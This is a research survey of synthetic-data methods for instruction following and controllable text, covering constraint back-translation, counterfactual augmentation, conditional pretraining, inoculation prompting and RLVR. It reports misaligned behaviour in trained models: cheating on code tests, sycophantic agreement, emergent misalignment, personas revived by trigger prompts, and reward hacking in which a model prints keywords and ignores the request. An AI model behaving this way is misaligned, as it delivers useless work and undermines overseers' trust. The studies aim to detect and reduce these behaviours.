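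To counter monotony, *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) turns real questions and requests into about 18 million templates. A small model replaces the specific parts of each request with blanks and describes the kind of document that could answer it. A search program then matches documents to templates, and another model fills in the blanks and extracts an answer, at least 80% of which must be text copied from the document. A judge model discards any request-answer pair it scores below 4 out of 5.

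This produced more than a billion pairs, enough to train models from scratch on instructions and answers alone. These models gave better answers on three benchmarks than models trained on the same amount of text from the original documents. However, most of the instructions are about a document's content rather than its form. The results therefore show that varied, realistic requests make good training data, but they provide little evidence about whether a model will write exactly three sentences when asked.

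### Listing the constraints an answer already meets

InstructCTG labels single sentences with a fixed set of tools, which would miss a constraint such as "explain the idea with a cooking analogy". A language model can read a whole answer and describe almost any feature it detects. *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to build a dataset called Crab. The method's name comes from machine translation, where researchers create training pairs by translating text back into the source language.

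They started with requests and answers from four existing datasets and kept only answers of more than 300 words, because longer answers tend to satisfy more constraints. They then

1. gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct a request, its answer and 13 example types of constraint, and asked it to list constraints that the answer already met;
2. had the same model check each constraint against the answer and removed those that failed;
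3. used ordinary programs for six types, such as length, where a program counts the words and writes a range that includes the true number;
4. removed near-duplicates, picked six to eight constraints at random, shuffled them and added them to the request.

The result was 13,500 examples with an average of 7.1 constraints each.

The usual alternative to back-translation was to add constraints to a request and ask a strong model for a new answer. If that model meets each of seven constraints 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all seven in only 0.9⁷, or 48%, of its answers. Training on the other 52% would teach a model that it can sometimes ignore part of an instruction. In back-translation, a model only has to judge whether an existing answer meets each constraint, which is easier than writing an answer that meets all seven, and a wrong constraint can be left out.

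Qi and colleagues also argue that models write better answers without constraints. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct answer 100 requests with and without constraints, and GPT-4o less often gave the constrained answers full marks for fluency, coherence, engagingness and understandability. One constrained answer contained the unfilled placeholder "[database name]". In Crab, the answers were written before the constraints, so the constraints could not have made them worse.

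Training Mistral-7B on a mixture of Crab and ShareGPT, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, raised its average score on IFEval from 25.2 to 54.5. Its score on FollowBench, a test with up to five constraints per request, rose from 10.1 to 43.3. Any decent instruction data would probably have produced most of this gain, because the starting model had received no instruction tuning. Conifer, a dataset for which GPT-4 wrote the requests, constraints and answers, is a more useful comparison. The same base model trained on Conifer scored 53.9 on IFEval and 44.9 on FollowBench. Crab therefore did about as well as Conifer, using a labeller that anyone could download.

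Qi and colleagues also trained the model on Crab in reverse, by having it read a request and an answer and list the constraints. When they removed the ordinary training on Crab and kept only this reverse training, the overall score fell from 48.9 to 48.0. Learning to recognise constraints was apparently almost as useful as practice in meeting them, although a difference this small could be noise.

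Crab was clearly weaker than Conifer on style constraints, such as writing like Shakespeare. The existing answers were written in much the same style, so the labeller rarely had an unusual style to describe. A method that starts with the constraint can use any style.

### Later versions, and constraints that give the answer away

Later researchers have used both orders. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) prompts a model to read an existing translation and list constraints on its content, numbers, style, format and language. *IFMTBench* (2026), a test of translation instructions, starts with a constraint, such as a list of required terms, and has a model write a source sentence to fit it. This prevents the mismatches that arise when a program attaches required terms to a sentence where they make no sense. Back-translation also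 prevents them, because it takes the constraint from the text.

In *RECAST*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches. They used nine programs and a language model to extract constraints from existing answers, and added some of these constraints to the original requests. They discarded the old answers, had several models write new ones, and kept the best by majority vote. Unlike the old answers, the new ones are not guaranteed to meet the constraints, so the method relies on better models and on selection.

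Guo and colleagues compared eight existing datasets with theirs by training the same base models on each. The scores below are the percentages of Llama-3.1-8B's responses that met all their constraints.

| Training data | IFEval (loose) | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|
| Crab | 42.1 | 41.9 |
| ShareGPT | 46.4 | 45.4 |
| Tülu 3 Persona IF | 73.9 | 55.4 |
| RECAST | 76.3 | 57.1 |

Training on Crab gave worse results than training on ordinary conversations from ShareGPT, which casts doubt on how much Crab's carefully matched constraints contributed to the earlier gains. Qi and colleagues had trained on both together and added reverse training, so this comparison doesn't test their full method. RECAST's large lead over Crab may partly reflect its source data, because Guo and colleagues took their original requests and answers from Tülu 3 Persona IF, which was already nearly as good. With Qwen2.5-7B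 as the base model, RECAST scored slightly below Tülu 3 Persona IF on IFEval but above it on FollowBench. A further round of RLVR, which rewarded the share of constraints met, raised the Llama model's scores to 77.4 and 61.8.

Back-translated constraints can also be too specific. Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *UNSPECIFIC*, had GPT-4.1 Mini extract 39 constraints from each news article in a set. One required the article to begin with "high schoolers walking out of class across Alaska". Few people requesting an article would specify this, and a model can satisfy it by copying the words. Sharma and colleagues warn that training on such constraints would reward copying.

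The remedy is to have the model look at two similar articles and list only the constraints that both satisfy. The Alaskan walkout then becomes a scene with students taking part in a protest. When the constraints came from one article, people preferred human-written ones by 23 percentage points. When they came from two articles and the researchers had made the easiest ones harder, people preferred the model's by 7 points.

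The researchers measured superficial compliance by shortening each finished article to a quarter of its length and checking the constraints again. GPT-5 Mini met 89.7% of the single-article constraints in its full articles, but the summaries met only 48.4%. This drop probably overstates the problem, since a short text has less room for 39 requirements. In a related experiment with news, GPT-5 Mini met 78.8% in full articles and 29.3% in the summaries, but only 37.1% when it wrote short articles directly. Length alone could therefore account for most of the drop. Sharma and colleagues tested models on their constraints but did not train any on them, so their concern about training remains a hypothesis.

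They also found the opposite problem. Between 50% and 60% of the constraints shared by two articles were so easy that a model satisfied them without seeing them. A model learns very little from such a constraint in training, because it can predict the text just as well if it ignores the constraint.

### When the model can ignore the instruction

A constraint can be demanding and still teach little if the rest of the input gives it away. Suppose a newspaper trains a model to write headlines, with an instruction that asks for a short or a long one. A program takes each instruction from the length of the real headline. In this invented set of 1,000 articles, long articles nearly always have long headlines:

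| | Short headline | Long headline |
|---|---|---|
| Short article | 450 | 50 |
| Long article | 50 | 450 |

The instruction correctly predicts the headline's length in all 1,000 examples, but the article's length also does so in 900 of them. A model that ignores the instruction and relies on the article's length will therefore be right 90% of the time, and only the other 100 examples train it to follow the instruction instead. Such a model fails when an editor wants a short headline for a long article, a combination that makes up 5% of the training data.

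The effect of the instruction on the headline's length is confounded by the article. The length varies with both, so the model can learn to predict the length from the article when it should use the instruction. If x is the article and a is the headline's length, p(a | x) differs from p(a), which means the article alone carries information about the length.

Chai, Pryzant and colleagues (2022), in *FAST*, looked for this problem in a public Microsoft news dataset. Its training set has 57,351 long headlines and 31,245 short ones, with the cutoff at 55 characters. A classifier that saw only the article predicted the headline's length category correctly 73% of the time, compared with 64% for always predicting "long". Article length was only a weak clue, with a correlation of 0.1. Particular words also helped, such as "usa today" for long headlines and "petfinder" for short ones. Real confounding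 can therefore consist of many small clues, which are harder to notice than the pattern in the invented table.

The researchers then trained BART, a small language model, to write headlines with a control code for "short" or "long". The model produced a headline of the requested length 89.6% of the time when the code matched the length of the article's real headline, but only 64.1% of the time when it didn't. Some articles may be harder to summarise in a short headline, so the training data may not explain the whole gap. Changing the data would show how much of the gap it explains.

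### Generating the missing examples

One way to balance the data is to show the model rare combinations more often. Chai and colleagues estimated p(a | x), the probability of a headline's length a given its article x, and sampled each example in proportion to 1 / p(a | x). In the invented table, a rare example with probability 0.1 gets a weight of 10, and a common one with probability 0.9 gets about 1.1. Each of the four cells then has a total weight of 500.

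The drawback is that the model trains repeatedly on the same few rare examples. Labelling errors make this worse, because a mislabelled text tends to look like a rare combination and so gets a high weight.

Their other method, feedback-aware self-training or FAST, creates new examples instead:

1. Train a model on the original data with control codes.
2. For each input, have this model write an output for every attribute value that the real output does not have. An article with a long headline gets a short one.
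3. Check each new output with a rule or a classifier, and discard it if it does not have the requested attribute.
4. Train a new model on the original and generated examples together.

The generated outputs are counterfactuals, which show what the text might have looked like with a different attribute. If every attempt succeeded, each article in the invented table would have both a short and a long headline, and all four cells would hold 500 examples. The model could then no longer predict a headline's length from the article, so it would have to use the code.

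Chai and colleagues tested both methods on headlines, sentences in reviews of scientific papers, and search advertisements. The last two tasks have nine categories each. The table shows the percentage of outputs that had the requested attribute.

| Task | Control codes only | Resampled data | FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 78.0 | 79.0 | 82.5 |
| Paper reviews | 76.5 | 71.2 | 87.1 |
| Search advertisements | 68.1 | 70.1 | 80.5 |

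FAST improved control on all three tasks without making the texts less similar to human-written ones, while resampling improved it slightly on two. For a short headline on an article about an earthquake-warning app, the original model produced "Did Los Angeles' ShakeAlertLA app fail to warn of earthquakes?" (62 characters). FAST produced "Did Los Angeles' ShakeAlertLA app fail? Not quite" (49 characters), which also answers the question.

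The researchers had to check the new examples, and they discarded 38% of the generated headlines, 25% of the review sentences and 40% of the advertisements. When they skipped this step, control fell by 7 to 12 points, and on headlines it fell to 73%, lower than with no added data. A model that often fails to follow its codes will also write training examples that don't match them, and the next model then learns from those mistakes. The check didn't have to be perfect, since control on paper reviews was still 86.1% with a much simpler classifier.

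The true gain on advertisements is probably smaller than the gain in the table, because the same classifier filtered the training examples and scored the final outputs. When five professional judges sorted the advertisements, FAST's advantage shrank from about 12 points to about 6, with 58.4% in the requested category against 52.1%.

FAST also assumes that every attribute value makes sense for every input. A headline can always be longer or shorter, but a paper review may have no authors' reply to discuss. Chai and colleagues acknowledge that a model that must write about a reply anyway has to make one up. A classifier that checks only the type of sentence will not catch this.

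### Datasets that label only one attribute

Confounding gets worse when developers combine datasets to control several attributes at once. They might take sentiment labels from film reviews, topic labels from news articles and toxicity labels from online comments. Each dataset has labels for only one attribute, so no example is labelled as both positive and about sport. The model may also learn that "positive" means "like a favourable film review".

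Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation with Disentangled Counterfactual Augmentation*, addressed such imbalances inside the model. They created counterfactual versions of the numerical vectors that represent a text's attributes, and did not have to write new texts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Lightweight Multi Aspect Controlled Text Generation Solution For Large Language Models*, worked on the texts and labels themselves, so that developers could use the result with any model. They had GPT-3.5 make three changes:

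- **Add missing labels.** It labelled film reviews for topic and toxicity, for example, and could decline when unsure. The researchers asked three times and kept only labels that were the same each time.
- **Make labels more precise.** A review labelled "negative" might become "disappointed".
- **Rewrite sentences from other datasets.** A news sentence might become positive or negative. The researchers discarded the half that had changed least, since many were near copies, and the tenth that had changed most.

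They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the original and the augmented data, keeping the total amount equal, and used classifiers to check the outputs. The figures are percentages.

| Training data | All three correct | Sentiment | Topic | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.14 | 98.86 | 41.89 | 51.35 |
| Augmented | 47.57 | 77.75 | 71.11 | 82.75 |
| Augmented, without rewriting | 29.67 | 93.27 | 55.61 | 59.68 |

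The share of outputs with all three attributes correct more than doubled, and it also rose for Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B. Of the three changes, rewriting contributed most. The share was 35.25% without the more precise labels and 44.03% without the added labels. Rewriting's larger contribution fits the idea that the model had tied sentiment to film reviews, because only rewriting puts positive and negative sentiment into other kinds of text.

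The attributes of the outputs also became less dependent on each other. Mutual information measures how much knowing one attribute helps predict another, and is zero when they are independent. It fell from 0.173 to 0.042 for sentiment and topic, but only from 0.331 to 0.231 for sentiment and toxicity, possibly because insults really are more common in negative texts.

Data augmentation lowered sentiment accuracy by 21 points. The original model was nearly perfect on sentiment but missed the requested topic more than half the time, so a developer who needed only positive or negative text would have done better with the original data.

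## Can prompts added to training text suppress an unwanted trait?

An instruction in training data usually describes something that users will later request, but developers can also use one to describe an unwanted trait and then leave it out once the model is in use. Suppose most of the shop's old recall notices are clear and accurate but blame the customer for the fault. A model trained on them would learn to write clearly and to blame customers. Deleting the notices that blame customers would remove most of the clear ones too. With the right labels or prompts, the model might learn from all the notices without learning to blame customers.

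### Tagging text as good or bad

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, did this with control codes, like the tags that CTRL used. Their method, conditional training, puts one of two tags before each sentence, or before each line of program code. A scoring program R rates each passage xᵢ. The passage gets the tag cᵢ = "good" if R(xᵢ) reaches a threshold t, and "bad" otherwise. Pretraining then maximises

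log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

added up over all documents. This is ordinary next-token prediction on tagged text. To generate text, a program supplies the "good" tag and lets the model continue. The model has also learned to predict tags, so it could write a "bad" one itself. The program prevents this by setting that tag's probability to zero, a detail given in *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024).

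An alternative to tagging is filtering, which discards low-scoring documents and repeats the others to keep the amount of training equal. With unlimited data, the two methods should produce similar text. With limited data, tagging has an advantage because a model can learn grammar and facts from an offensive paragraph without learning to write like it by default.

Korbak and colleagues trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens, aiming to reduce toxic language, personal information and breaches of a Python style guide. Tagging cut the average toxicity score of the output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering reduced style breaches further than tagging did, but on personal information and code it moved the model furthest from GPT-3, which the researchers took as a sign of lost ability. On a separate programming test, however, filtering did at least as well as tagging.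 As in the tests of InstructCTG, the scores would not show the labelling program's mistakes.

Tagging worked best when it began at the start of training. On personal information, where lower scores are better, the model scored 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 with tags only in the second half and 0.0023 with tags only in the last tenth. The tagged model was harder to provoke into toxic replies than an ordinary model, but its replies kept getting worse over ten rounds of increasingly effective hostile prompts, with no sign of levelling off.

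### Requesting the trait in training only

Tagging requires some good passages for the model to learn from, but sometimes every example has the unwanted trait. In October 2025, two groups published a method for such data in separate papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025). They add an instruction to the training examples telling the model to show the unwanted trait, leave the answers unchanged, and train as usual. They then remove the instruction when they test the model.

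In their simplest example, Tan and colleagues took short maths questions in English and had a model write the answers in Spanish and in capital letters, such as "72 CLIPS EN TOTAL EN ABRIL Y MAYO". A model trained on these answers learns to use both Spanish and capitals, even on unrelated questions. To keep only the capitals, the researchers added "You always respond in Spanish." during training to the system prompt, the developer's instruction that precedes the user's message. They asked for capitals instead when they wanted to keep only the Spanish.

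The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B then answered unrelated questions when the system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant. Be concise." The figures are percentages of its answers.

| Trait requested in training | English in capitals | Spanish in ordinary letters |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 0 |
| Spanish | 75 | 0 |
| Capitals | 0 | 96 |

No training answer was in capitalized English or in ordinary Spanish, so the model separated two traits that always appeared together in its training data. The separation was sometimes weaker. Without "Be concise", the share of answers in capitalized English fell from 75% to 35%. With GPT-4.1, asking for Spanish in training also made the model learn the capitals less well.

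### Why a request can reduce a trait

When a model trains on a token, the push to make that token more likely is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave it. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 after a question in English, the push is 0.99. If the system prompt asks for Spanish, the probability might be 0.95 and the push only 0.05. The request doesn't make capital letters more likely, so training still has to teach the model to use them.

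Tan and colleagues propose that inoculation works because the request makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change how the model behaves in general. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures the strength of a request as log p(answer | with request) − log p(answer | without it), which is about 4.6 for the Spanish word.

Wichers and colleagues turn the idea into a rough formula for the level of a trait, T:

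T(after training, no request) − T(before training, no request) = k × [T(training data) − T(before training, with request)]

The factor k is the share of the training effect that carries over when the request is absent. Suppose T runs from 0 to 100, the training data scores 90, the untrained model scores 10, and k is 1. Ordinary training raises the model's score by 80 points, to 90. If a request brings the untrained model to 80, training with that request adds only 10 points, so the model ends at 20 without it. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini and eight traits, k was usually close to 1.

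The formula implies that developers can compare requests before training and choose the one that brings out the trait most strongly. In four of five tests, the correlation between how strongly a request brought out the trait and how much it later helped was between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth test used Qwen 2 7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. None of the requests changed its behaviour before training, so the formula predicted that none would help, but they did, and much more than unrelated instructions. The model may have learned during training what the requests meant, which the formula does not account for.

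Tan and colleagues tested the explanation by first teaching a model that a persona called Bob speaks Spanish. Training with the prompt "You are Bob." then suppressed Spanish about as well as training with an explicit request for Spanish. A similar test with Alice, who writes in capitals, showed a weaker effect. In another experiment, training on number lists written by an owl-loving model raised how often GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. Adding "You love owls" to the training prompt prevented the increase, but so did "You hate owls", while "You love birds" did not. Evidently, a particular word sometimes matters more than the meaning of the prompt.

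### From capital letters to harmful behaviour

The main use of inoculation so far is against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. Tan and colleagues produced it in GPT-4.1 by training on insecure code, on answers that cheat on tasks, and even on odd tastes such as "out-of-tune recorder solos". Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced harmful answers in all three cases. The models still wrote insecure code when asked to program, because the added prompt described general malice, not the coding fault.

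Wichers and colleagues inoculated against four traits:

- **Cheating on code:** Qwen 2 7B trained on programs that returned a fixed value to pass one visible test. The added instruction asked for code that "should only work on the provided test case". Two of the four instructions they tried left the model solving more problems correctly than before training, although every training answer was a cheat.
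- **A misleading pattern:** Llama 3 8B trained on restaurant reviews in which a mention of ambiance always went with a high rating. Stating this pattern in the prompt recovered most of the accuracy that the confounded data had cost. Stating a false pattern about food or shoe size helped much less.
- **Agreeing with wrong answers:** Gemma 2B trained on conversations in which the user's maths was always right. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced its later agreement with wrong solutions, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit.
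- **Abuse:** Qwen 2 7B trained on persuasive but toxic replies from an online forum. Four of five requests for mean or harassing replies lowered toxicity compared with adding a safety instruction only at test time.

Anthropic reported that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in a production reinforcement learning set-up where models had learned to cheat on tasks, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic has also started using the method to train Claude.

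Inoculation also seems to work about as well on models whose developers selected pretraining data to encourage good behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested it on such models with 6.9 billion parameters and found that its effect was within 3 percentage points of its effect on an ordinary model.

### When the trait comes back

A model can fit inoculated data by treating the trait as obedience to the request, or by learning the trait in full along with a rule to show it only when the prompt looks like the training prompt. Either way, it would behave well in a test without the request. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that a fixed but arbitrary training prompt can also keep a trait from appearing elsewhere, which favours the second explanation. But unrelated prompts failed in both October papers,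 which is evidence for the first. The two effects can occur together.

Tan and colleagues had already found that their inoculated models gave harmful answers again when told "You are evil", and sometimes when told "You write secure code", which they called surprising. The 2026 conference version of *Inoculation Prompting* has a more cautious title, which replaces "can suppress" with "can reduce trait expression".

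Dubiński and colleagues studied how easily a trait returns. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, together with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in the answer format of those 90 examples, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten made the claim at most 1% of the time when tested without the instruction, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when it was included. Other test prompts also brought the persona back, including "Never adopt any unexpected characters" and "When roleplaying, be funny!", which produced rates from 0% to 90% depending on the model. A different training instruction worked much better, and only prompts very close to it revived the persona.

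*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented token as the cue for unsafe behaviour. Without a cue, 21% of the model's answers on one set of questions were misaligned. A prompt containing the ordinary word "quarantine" raised this to 51%. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts tended to revive a trait when they put the model in an internal state like the one from training. This similarity predicted the trait's return better than similar wording did, but the evidence is correlational and covers two traits in Qwen2.5 models.

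Diluting bad data with good data can also make an unwanted trait depend on the prompt, even without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead. A developer who doesn't know about the fish recipes has little reason to test prompts about fishing, and so could miss the misalignment.

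Dubiński and colleagues suggest several reasons why Anthropic's result was better than theirs. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, which the request already explains well. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers, 11.6% of its answers to other questions were misaligned once the request was restored, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Anthropic's models also wrote out their reasoning. With DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers with reasoning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 18.4% to 3.1%, although even empty reasoning tags lowered it to 6.3%. Cheating on a task may also be less closely tied to other bad behaviour than a Hitler persona is. Finally, Anthropic tested its models without the training request, so its figures do not show what would happen if a user supplied a similar one.

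### When a wanted trait disappears too

A prompt that asks for an unwanted trait may also bring out a wanted one, and the model then learns less of both. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on empathetic, playful responses. They wanted it to learn only the empathy, so their training prompts asked for playfulness. The model learned neither trait, because playful responses tend to be empathetic. The same approach worked well when they wanted the model to learn playfulness but not brevity.

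Even an unrelated trait can become tied to the training prompt, because the model never practises it without that prompt. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, address this with a small set of clean examples that show the wanted trait alone. In the shop's case, these would be the few notices that are clear and polite. Their method, stratified inoculation prompting,

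1. selects examples that almost certainly lack the unwanted trait, 5% of the data in the main experiments;
2. pairs them with varied prompts that don't request the trait, including some that forbid it;
3. repeats them until they make up 25% of the training examples;
4. adds the usual request to everything else.

The method was tested on six pairs of traits, using models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. On average it kept more of the wanted trait than ordinary inoculation, and in every pair the unwanted trait appeared less often under prompts that did not ask for it. Repeating the clean examples while keeping the request on all of them helped less, so some of the benefit came from varying the prompts. Wrongly selecting an example as clean does more harm than wrongly leaving one out. For example, a rude notice among the clean examples teaches the model to be rude under ordinary prompts, while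 a polite notice with an unnecessary request does little harm.

The model still showed the unwanted trait when asked for it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues could mostly limit this to prompts containing a password, which a company could remove from users' messages. But they built their clean and mixed examples deliberately and have not tested whether a program can identify the clean ones in real data.

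### Knowing what to request

A developer has to know about a trait before asking for it. For example, the shop can ask for notices that blame customers only if someone has seen that its notices do this. Wichers and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that choosing a good request also requires a way to measure the trait.

Knowing which trait to suppress may not be enough to write a prompt that works. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts asking for bad medical advice and similar behaviour often failed to elicit that behaviour before training, possibly because the models refused. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports that none of the prompts tried on a dataset of realistic cheating cleanly reduced the unwanted trait.

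Inoculating everything as a precaution may teach the model to ignore instructions if the answers don't show the requested trait. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of task performance when they inoculated clean data, but the model trained on clean forum replies scored lower on IFEval. A reply in the online discussion *Any guesses for what's going on in Wichers et al. 3.6.1?* accepts the concern and recommends adding the request only to examples that a rough check marks as bad.

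Wichers and colleagues also found that inoculation made two of six models more willing to misbehave on request, and they suggest adding examples in which the model refuses harmful instructions. In a post about the study, Anthropic says that more passes through the training data sometimes weakened the protection. Wichers and colleagues suspect that long training overrides the model's original understanding of the request, and they propose mixing in ordinary instruction-following data to preserve it.

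## Does trained control extend to unseen constraints?

No training set can include every constraint that users will think of. The shop might want a notice in which each sentence is exactly two words longer than the last, and a developer is unlikely to have planned for that. InstructCTG did nearly as well on humour and politeness as a model that had trained on them, but ordinary text contains plenty of both, so they are an easier test than constraints that people rarely follow when they write.

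### Memorised constraint types

IFEval uses only 25 constraint templates, such as "at most N sentences". A developer can fill these templates with other numbers and words, train on the results and raise a model's score without copying any test questions. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that targeted synthetic data is the most common way to improve instruction following, and that the developers of Nemotron-4 340B built theirs from IFEval's constraint types. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Frontier models now score near perfect, according to *ComplexIF* (2026).

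To measure how much of this skill carried over, Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, a test of 300 prompts that combine 58 new constraint templates with unpublished requests from real chatbot users. Some constraints are fairly natural, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. Others are closer to word games, such as alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, scored below 50%.

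Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval. That is probably true, but they also deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench, and counting syllables is harder than writing in lowercase. A low IFBench score therefore reflects both how unfamiliar the constraints are and how difficult they are. Stronger evidence comes from training models on known sets of constraints and then testing them on unseen ones.

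### A reward for every constraint met

Pyatkin and colleagues used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which needs no example answers. They wrote another 29 constraints for training, called IFTrain, with a verifier for each. The training then works as follows:

1. A program takes a request from a public instruction dataset and adds between one and six constraints from IFTrain and IFEval, avoiding pairs that contradict each other.
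2. The model writes 16 responses to the prompt.
3. The verifiers check each response, and a program adds up the rewards.
4. An algorithm called GRPO makes responses that scored above the average of the 16 more likely, and those below it less likely.

The reward for a response to a prompt with n constraints is

R = v₁m₁w₁ + v₂m₂w₂ + … + vₙmₙwₙ

Here vᵢ is the verifier's result for constraint i, and the multiplier mᵢ and weight wᵢ set how much that constraint counts.

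Suppose the shop wants a recall notice that has exactly three sentences, omits the word "defect" and uses the word "refund" exactly twice. Each verifier returns 1 or 0, and all multipliers and weights are 1. One response reads: "We are recalling the K2 kettle because it can leak. Please stop using it and return it to any of our shops. We will give you a full refund." It has three sentences and avoids "defect", but it uses "refund" only once, so R = 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The response "Kettle. Refund. Refund." gets 3. If the 16 responses average 2, training makes the useless notice more likely and does not push the probability of the useful one up or down.

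### Which training constraints helped

Pyatkin and colleagues got better results by training with up to five or six constraints per prompt than with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. This may be because responses to a prompt with six constraints vary more in score, which gives GRPO more training signal.

The range of numbers in the training constraints also mattered. In one experiment, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences was tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on separate ranges like this consistently did worse on IFEval than models trained on the test range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test range did as well as the latter or better. The models had evidently learned something about particular numbers as well as what "at most" means, so a developer who expects short notices should include small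 numbers in training.

When a whole family of constraints was left out of training, IFEval scores fell most for length and keyword constraints. They barely changed for capital letters or format, staying at about 89.65%. The starting model already met 94.2% of IFEval's format constraints, compared with 68.6% of those on length, so it had little left to learn about format. The steady score without format constraints therefore may not show that training on other constraints can replace training on format.

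Pyatkin and colleagues also trained models on all of IFTrain plus 5 to 25 of the IFEval templates. Adding more templates raised scores on IFEval but made much less difference on IFBench, which tests constraints the models were not trained on.

Some IFBench constraints closely resemble ones in IFTrain, though. Both lists contain a constraint, in almost the same words, that a given keyword must appear at a given position in a given sentence. One IFTrain constraint requires a palindrome, and one in IFBench requires ten. IFTrain also has a constraint on using one keyword once and another twice, which IFBench extends to four keywords. Most IFBench constraints have no such close match in IFTrain, but a rise in the score can come partly from those that do.

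### Rewards against preference pairs

Verifiers can also help make data for other kinds of training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, making it more likely to write the better one and less likely to write the worse one. Pyatkin and colleagues had five models answer prompts with up to five constraints. They paired answers that met every constraint with answers that missed at least one, then ran DPO and GRPO on the same prompts. They started from two versions of Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. One had trained only on example answers, and the other had also trained with DPO.

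| Starting model | Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | DPO | 76.89 | 25.2 |
| Example answers only | GRPO | 85.77 | 28.6 |
| Example answers and DPO | DPO | 79.67 | 29.3 |
| Example answers and DPO | GRPO | 89.65 | 30.6 |

GRPO did better in both cases, by 9 to 10 points on IFEval but only 1 to 3 on IFBench, so most of its advantage was on constraint types the model was trained on.

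The preference pairs also came mostly from easy prompts. The five models met every constraint in only 6% to 26% of their answers. Of these perfect answers, 54% were for prompts with a single constraint and 2% for prompts with five. GRPO can learn without perfect answers, because a response that meets four of five constraints still scores higher than one that meets three.

### What the gains cost

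The full recipe gave much larger gains on IFBench. The table shows the results for the Tülu model that had already been trained with DPO. The last column is for a variant that also used a reward model, which is trained to predict how much people would like an answer. AlpacaEval 2 uses an LLM judge to compare answers to ordinary requests, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| Test | Before | Verifiers only | Verifiers and reward model |
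|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 83.2 | not reported |

The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures, with IFEval rising from 82.4 to 92.2 and IFBench from 28.9 to 45.9. In the paper's tables, 82.4 and 28.9 are the scores of the finished Tülu 3 model, not the version the researchers trained further, and 45.9 is the score of a trained Qwen model. The latest version of the paper is worth checking before quoting the results.

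IFBench scores improved most for constraints on individual words, from 7.0% to 48.1%. Scores for constraints on sentences rose less, from 13.3% to 36.7%. Models that started without any instruction tuning and learned to reason before answering did even better on IFBench, with 54.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and 53.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers credit the reasoning, but the starting models also differed.

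The fall on AlpacaEval shows that the trained model had become worse at ordinary requests. One training prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. It also required at least 972 words, several keywords including "interview" and "shoulder", and six highlighted passages. An over-optimised model ignored the pricing question and repeatedly printed the keywords in bold.

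The reward model was meant to prevent such answers. If V is the total reward from the verifiers and S is the reward model's score, the final reward is

- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7;
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or lower;
- V if V is 0 or lower.

If the reward model gave the useful kettle notice an 8 and "Kettle. Refund. Refund." a 1, their rewards would be 3 and 2.5, so the useful notice would get the higher reward. In the experiment, this change recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval but eliminated about three quarters of the gain on IFBench. The first model probably met many of the extra constraints in answers that neglected the task.

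Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern in publicly released models. In all three pairs of OLMo 3 models they compared, the RLVR version satisfied more constraints than the DPO version but wrote worse responses. In their own training runs, quality fell by 2.05 points out of 10 on prompts where the model learned to satisfy the verifier, and by 1.26 points on prompts where it satisfied the verifier both before and after training. The difficulty of the constraints can't explain the second drop, because the original model had met the same constraints with better answers.

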